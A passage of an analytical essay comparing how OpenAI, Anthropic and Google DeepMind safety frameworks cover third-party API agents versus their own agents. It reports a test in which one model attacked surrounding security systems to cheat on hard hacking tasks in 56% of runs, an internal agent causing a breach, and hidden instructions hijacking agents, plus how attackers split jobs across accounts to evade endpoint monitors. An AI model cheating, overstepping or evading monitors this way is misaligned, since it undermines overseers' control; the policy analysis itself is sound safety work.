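- smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability

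OpenAI does not specify who must have built the agentic system. The clause is about deployments, and only OpenAI can carry out the duties attached to it, so it more naturally means that OpenAI assesses its own agents as systems and covers customers' agents by assessing the model they use. Taken alone, though, the phrase "agentic system" could include MDASH, Microsoft's cyber scaffold, which has run on OpenAI's models. If the scope is ambiguous, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides.

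Hosted services fall between the two cases. OpenAI added computer use to its Agents API in September 2026, which could count as a significant new feature of an existing deployment. If a customer writes its own loop and connects the same model to a desktop, OpenAI has not changed anything that would trigger the clause.

OpenAI has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal compliance in California and the EU. It applies to models, but commits the company to considering each model's "release and distribution strategy" when choosing safeguards. It also covers much smaller disasters, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in losses.

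The difference between $200 billion and $1 billion of damage matters for a popular third-party agent. If each fraudulent invoice cost $20,000, it would take 10 million of them to cause $200 billion of damage, but only 50,000 to cause $1 billion. An attack that hijacked one accounting agent with 50,000 business customers could, in principle, cause $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The attack would still have to fit one of OpenAI's systemic risks, probably large-scale cyberattack.

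Anthropic's early policies assigned each capability level an "AI Safety Level", a set of safeguards the company had to put in place. According to GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause if it could not introduce them in time. The current policy is organised around a safety roadmap and Risk Reports, with safety levels now in an appendix. Section 3.1 sets the scope and timing of the Risk Reports. For customers' agents, it therefore matters whether a Risk Report considers what people can build with Claude, as well as Claude Code and Anthropic's other products.

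Google DeepMind's framework also starts from the model, identifying capability levels at which a frontier model would need additional safeguards. How a model is released can still affect what is assessed. In October 2025, Google left Gemini 2.5 Computer Use unassessed because of the narrow tool it came with. The previous version of the framework, which Google DeepMind dates to 22 September 2025, applied at the time.

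Meta and xAI have also published safety frameworks, and both have released the weights of some of their models. A customer that downloads the weights runs the model on its own servers, so the developer can't put a classifier in front of it or close the customer's account. For those models, the developer has to rely on tests before release and on training that a determined customer may be able to undo.

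### Whether evaluations represent both

OpenAI's framework, as written, does well on this test. Under Section 3.1, testing aims to approximate everything a capable attacker could get out of the model. Testers are supposed to use the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". If OpenAI releases the weights, testers should also try fine-tuning. This standard fits a customer's agent better than OpenAI's own products, where an attacker would have to get past refusals and monitors.

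Some of the thresholds also describe a model with tools. The Critical cyber threshold refers to a "tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Another covers a model that, when connected to laboratory equipment, could complete the whole process of making a biological threat. OpenAI cannot measure either capability properly without a scaffold.

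OpenAI doesn't explain how its testers decide which scaffold is best, and a specialised design such as Johan Land's puzzle solver may not exist yet when they run the test. The framework allows for this by treating any single measurement as a lower bound, and OpenAI promises to reassess evaluations "as needed" when elicitation improves. But the framework doesn't give a numerical safety margin or a deadline for reassessment.

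METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation among the elements that frameworks share. This 2025 comparison predates all the current versions except OpenAI's. Companies that share this aim may not all test equally thoroughly, and METR notes that each policy takes its own approach.

These evaluations also mainly measure what a model could do for an attacker, and don't measure how easily someone could deceive the model with a supplier's invoice. A model could therefore be below every capability threshold and still be a poor payment agent.

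### Whether the required safeguards operate on both routes

For each deployment, OpenAI identifies the ways severe harm could happen in the proposed setting, chooses safeguards against each one, and decides how to measure those safeguards and how well they must work. Its staff put the results in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

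This process fits the idea of holding first-party and third-party agents to one standard while using different safeguards for each. It could also save work, because OpenAI lets one deployment reuse safeguards from another. However, a reused safeguard may work less well in the second deployment.

The appendix lists claims OpenAI could use to show that a deployment is safe. The table applies them to an agent that a customer built from scratch.

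| Claim | OpenAI's own agent | A customer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Users can't obtain the dangerous capability | Refusals and resistance to jailbreaks | The same training, but the customer writes more of the instructions |
| Monitoring catches misuse in time | OpenAI sees the user's account | OpenAI sees the customer's account, and may not know who the user is |
| Only trusted people have access | OpenAI checks the user | OpenAI checks the customer |
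| The model can't cause severe harm alone | Capability tests | Capability tests, if the customer's scaffold is no better than OpenAI's |
| The model has good values and follows instructions | Training | The same training |
| People and AI oversee its actions | OpenAI's monitors and approval steps | OpenAI's monitors; the customer must build the approval steps |
| The system limits what it can reach | OpenAI designs the sandbox and permissions | The customer designs them |

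The claims about training apply to the API with little change. The claims about the agent's environment depend on the customer, so OpenAI can't use them for the API unless it checks what customers have built or supplies the environment itself.

According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, developers can build the Codex sandbox into their own tools. The sandbox leaves many files on the computer readable by default, so a customer that turns on network access would need to consider which secrets those files contain.

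The framework's requirements are also uneven. At the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) for large-scale use inside OpenAI. Examples of the misalignment safeguards include sandboxes, restricted permissions and human approval, which are much like the protections in OpenAI's agent products. An outside firm could run just as many agents, but the table of thresholds does not list misalignment safeguards as a requirement for external release.

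Another part of the framework reduces this gap. If a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI's "potential response" to long-range autonomy is to require a safeguards report on misalignment. That response is not limited to internal use, but its wording sounds less firm than the requirements in the main table.

### Astra on the two routes

OpenAI exceeded this minimum for Astra by adding misalignment safeguards to external deployments. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that, after a first release to selected organisations, OpenAI promised access to paying ChatGPT customers and API developers in the same period. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents the model's strengthened protections as a response to its Critical rating.

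Improvements in training should help on both routes. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave each model very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI ran this test without its cyber safeguards, so the result is better evidence about the model than about ChatGPT or the API.

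OpenAI also runs classifiers that look for cyber misuse, and monitors that examine the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. For accounts OpenAI judges to be higher risk, the model refuses a wider range of requests and the monitoring systems consider more of the account's activity. On the API, one dangerous user could therefore cause stricter refusals for a customer's other users, unless OpenAI can tell the users apart.

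When the misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, users may be able to review the action and continue. On the API, the task stops. The API rule is at least as safe, but it makes false alarms more disruptive. OpenAI warns that legitimate tasks may trigger the monitor, particularly when an agent runs for a long time.

Suppose the invoice agent is halfway through 40 payments when this happens. The software firm must work out which payments went through before it restarts the job, or it could pay some suppliers twice. A good scaffold would record each payment as it goes through. There is no reason for OpenAI's framework to require that record, because the monitor has already dealt with the severe risk.

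Monitoring may also differ between OpenAI's staff and its customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the company monitors frontier models in "most internal and external deployment settings" and in all internal deployments that use tools. It does not say the same of all external deployments that use tools. OpenAI had a particular reason to tighten internal monitoring because its own agents had caused the Hugging Face breach. The company believes the safeguards then in use for customers would have prevented the attack. So a model developer's internal agent can have weaker safeguards than its customers' agents, at least during testing.

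### Whether a change triggers reassessment

OpenAI's clause on changed deployment conditions works best when OpenAI makes the change. If OpenAI makes fine-tuning available or adds a major tool, its staff know and can ask whether the old reports still apply. But OpenAI may never find out when the software firm gives its agent permission to change suppliers' bank details.

OpenAI has two indirect ways to catch important changes. It promises to watch for advances in scaffolds and elicitation, and to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working. A published scaffold like MDASH could prompt a reassessment under the first promise. OpenAI probably wouldn't notice a private one until something went wrong or it saw unusual traffic.

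OpenAI's governance framework may add a more regular check. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a news summary, says OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and must revise a report if new integrations increase the risk. That wording could include customers' integrations, though OpenAI would first have to know about them.

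Google DeepMind promises to detect dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle", so its duty continues after launch. However, its test is still whether the model has reached a given level, and a new permission can make an agent more dangerous without making the model more capable. Anthropic's policy relies on Risk Reports and on external review of some of them. A change Anthropic described in April 2026 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request an external review. The Trust could use such a review to check whether a report properly accounts for customers' scaffolds.

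All three companies could learn about a new general method of building agents and reassess their models, but none has a practical way to reassess every customer's agent when that agent's permissions change.

### ChatGPT agent's High rating

OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its biology monitor, expert reviewers and bans because it treated the product as High capability in biology. A similar agent built by a customer would have had some or none of these protections, depending on the model it used.

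If OpenAI had offered the same High-rated model through the API, that would have been a new deployment, and the framework would have required enough protection against misuse before release. The biology monitor could have worked there too, because the traffic it checked also passes through OpenAI's servers when a customer runs the agent loop. It would have missed only the work that the customer's software did without calling the model.

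Banning dangerous users would have been harder on the API, where the attacker might be one of thousands of people using a customer's research agent. OpenAI could ban the customer, but it would need the customer's help to remove one person. The user identifiers OpenAI now offers API customers would make this easier, but they are optional.

A customer could also have combined an older model with a browser and a terminal. If that model was not rated High, building the new agent would not have required a Safeguards Report. OpenAI would argue that it had already evaluated the older model with strong scaffolds, so the same tools should not have made the model much more capable than expected.

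OpenAI's assessment needed to extend beyond ChatGPT, but what else it needed to cover depends on why ChatGPT agent was rated High. If the model was the reason, every way of accessing it needed safeguards. If the tools were the reason, OpenAI needed to ask whether customers could add similar tools to models it had already released.

OpenAI has sometimes put safeguards in the product first. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reports that chief executive Sam Altman planned to start with product restrictions to keep people from using the coding models for crime. Such restrictions can protect the first release, but the developer has to move them to the model's servers before opening the API.

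### The misuse classifiers on Claude Opus 5

Anthropic runs real-time classifiers on Opus 5 to detect chemical, biological and cyber misuse, and these almost certainly cover API traffic. Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other API clients, so it would be difficult to limit the classifiers to Cowork. API customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences would also have little reason to apply for adjusted safeguards if the classifiers did not affect them.

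The exemptions depend on who the customer is and what work it does. A vetted security firm might need Claude to write an attack on a client's system, which a classifier would normally block. Exempting such a firm is reasonable, and under OpenAI's framework, trusted access is one way to show that a deployment is safe. But the firm's agent could be among the most capable built on the model. Anyone granting an exemption should consider the agent and who can use it, as well as the firm's reputation.

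Consistency is harder to judge on cloud platforms, because Anthropic's checks might not run the same way on Amazon Bedrock. A framework that requires protection on every route must require equivalent protection from AWS, wherever the classifier runs. Customers can ask about this protection but should not test it with dangerous requests.

### How far the dividing line holds

These cases suggest that safeguards against catastrophic misuse operate at the endpoint, the servers where requests reach the model, and cover both first-party and third-party agents. They also suggest that safeguards against hidden instructions, mistakes and excessive permissions belong to the product and fall outside the frameworks' thresholds.

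For closed models, classifiers and refusals can reach both routes. But bans work less well when OpenAI doesn't know the user, exemptions remove some protection, and another company may operate the endpoint. OpenAI's appendix includes severe harm by a model that an adversary has "subverted", which would cover an agent hijacked by hidden instructions. Whether a case counts depends on the size and kind of harm, not on how the attacker gained control.

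| What goes wrong | Within the frameworks' aims? | Main protection | Does it reach a customer's agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user seeks help with a biological weapon | Yes | Refusals, classifiers, bans | Mostly; bans are harder |
| A user directs a major cyberattack | Yes | Refusals, classifiers, vetted access | Mostly; exemptions need care |
| Hidden instructions turn an agent against a power grid | Yes, if the harm could be severe | Training, monitors, limited permissions | Partly; the customer sets permissions |
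| Hidden instructions redirect one invoice payment | No | Injection checks, approved accounts, confirmation | Only what the customer builds or inherits |
| The agent pays the wrong supplier by mistake | No | Confirmation and payment limits | Only what the customer builds |

The case in the third row is the hardest for the frameworks because the risk is severe and customers control the safeguards that would limit the damage.

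### What independent assessors criticise

Outside assessments give reasons to doubt how firmly the frameworks bind the companies, even where a clause appears to cover both routes. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, finds version 2 clearer and more sensible than version 1. But it calls the framework underspecified, especially on misalignment, and objects that its safeguards sections set no required level of assurance. Without one, OpenAI could find the safeguards "sufficient" for both ChatGPT and the API while demanding much stronger evidence for one than for the other.

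*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the framework's new set of tracked capability levels and higher security standard but calls its governance section thin. It concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. OpenAI's framework has a similar weakness because the company's leadership can act without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, although the board of directors can reverse a decision.

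These criticisms are about the frameworks in general, but they apply more strongly to third-party agents, because many of those are private, while outsiders can at least try ChatGPT and Claude Code.

### Whether endpoint controls are enough

The companies have good reason to leave ordinary fraud out of their frameworks. A framework that covered every wrong payment would be enormous, and the staff running it would have less time for the risks that could kill thousands of people. Model developers can also deal with smaller harms through usage policies and ordinary product safety.

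For biology, the case for endpoint controls is strong. An attacker wants information from the model, and every answer has to pass through the developer's servers, whatever scaffold the attacker uses. If the classifier detects a dangerous answer, it doesn't matter whether the request came from ChatGPT, a research agent or a simple script.

The defence is weaker when an agent acts. A command to restart a machine looks the same whether the machine is a spare laptop or part of a hospital's network. The endpoint may receive only the command, while the customer knows which machine it will reach. An attacker can also split a job among several accounts or several companies' models, so that no developer sees enough to recognise it. OpenAI has made Astra's safeguards better at handling context from more than one conversation, but OpenAI still can't see what a customer sends to Claude or Gemini.

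Critics can therefore object that nobody has to assess the combined system. OpenAI assesses the model and its own deployment. The customer chooses the tools and permissions but does not have to write a Capabilities Report or a Safeguards Report. The AI Act does not require a full assessment either if the agent falls outside its high-risk uses. Both companies can follow the rules that apply to them and still miss a danger that appears only when the model is combined with the customer's tools and permissions.

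Inspecting every customer's agent would be impractical for OpenAI or Anthropic, and most of those agents could never cause severe harm. Under a better rule, the developer and the customer would jointly assess an agent when the customer combines a High-rated model with unusual power, such as control of critical infrastructure, or with an exemption from the misuse classifiers. The developer already knows which customers have exemptions, so it could start with them.

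The developer could tell other customers what its own assessment assumes. OpenAI says it documents why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". If the justification assumes that agents lack access to certain systems, a customer who grants that access needs to know.
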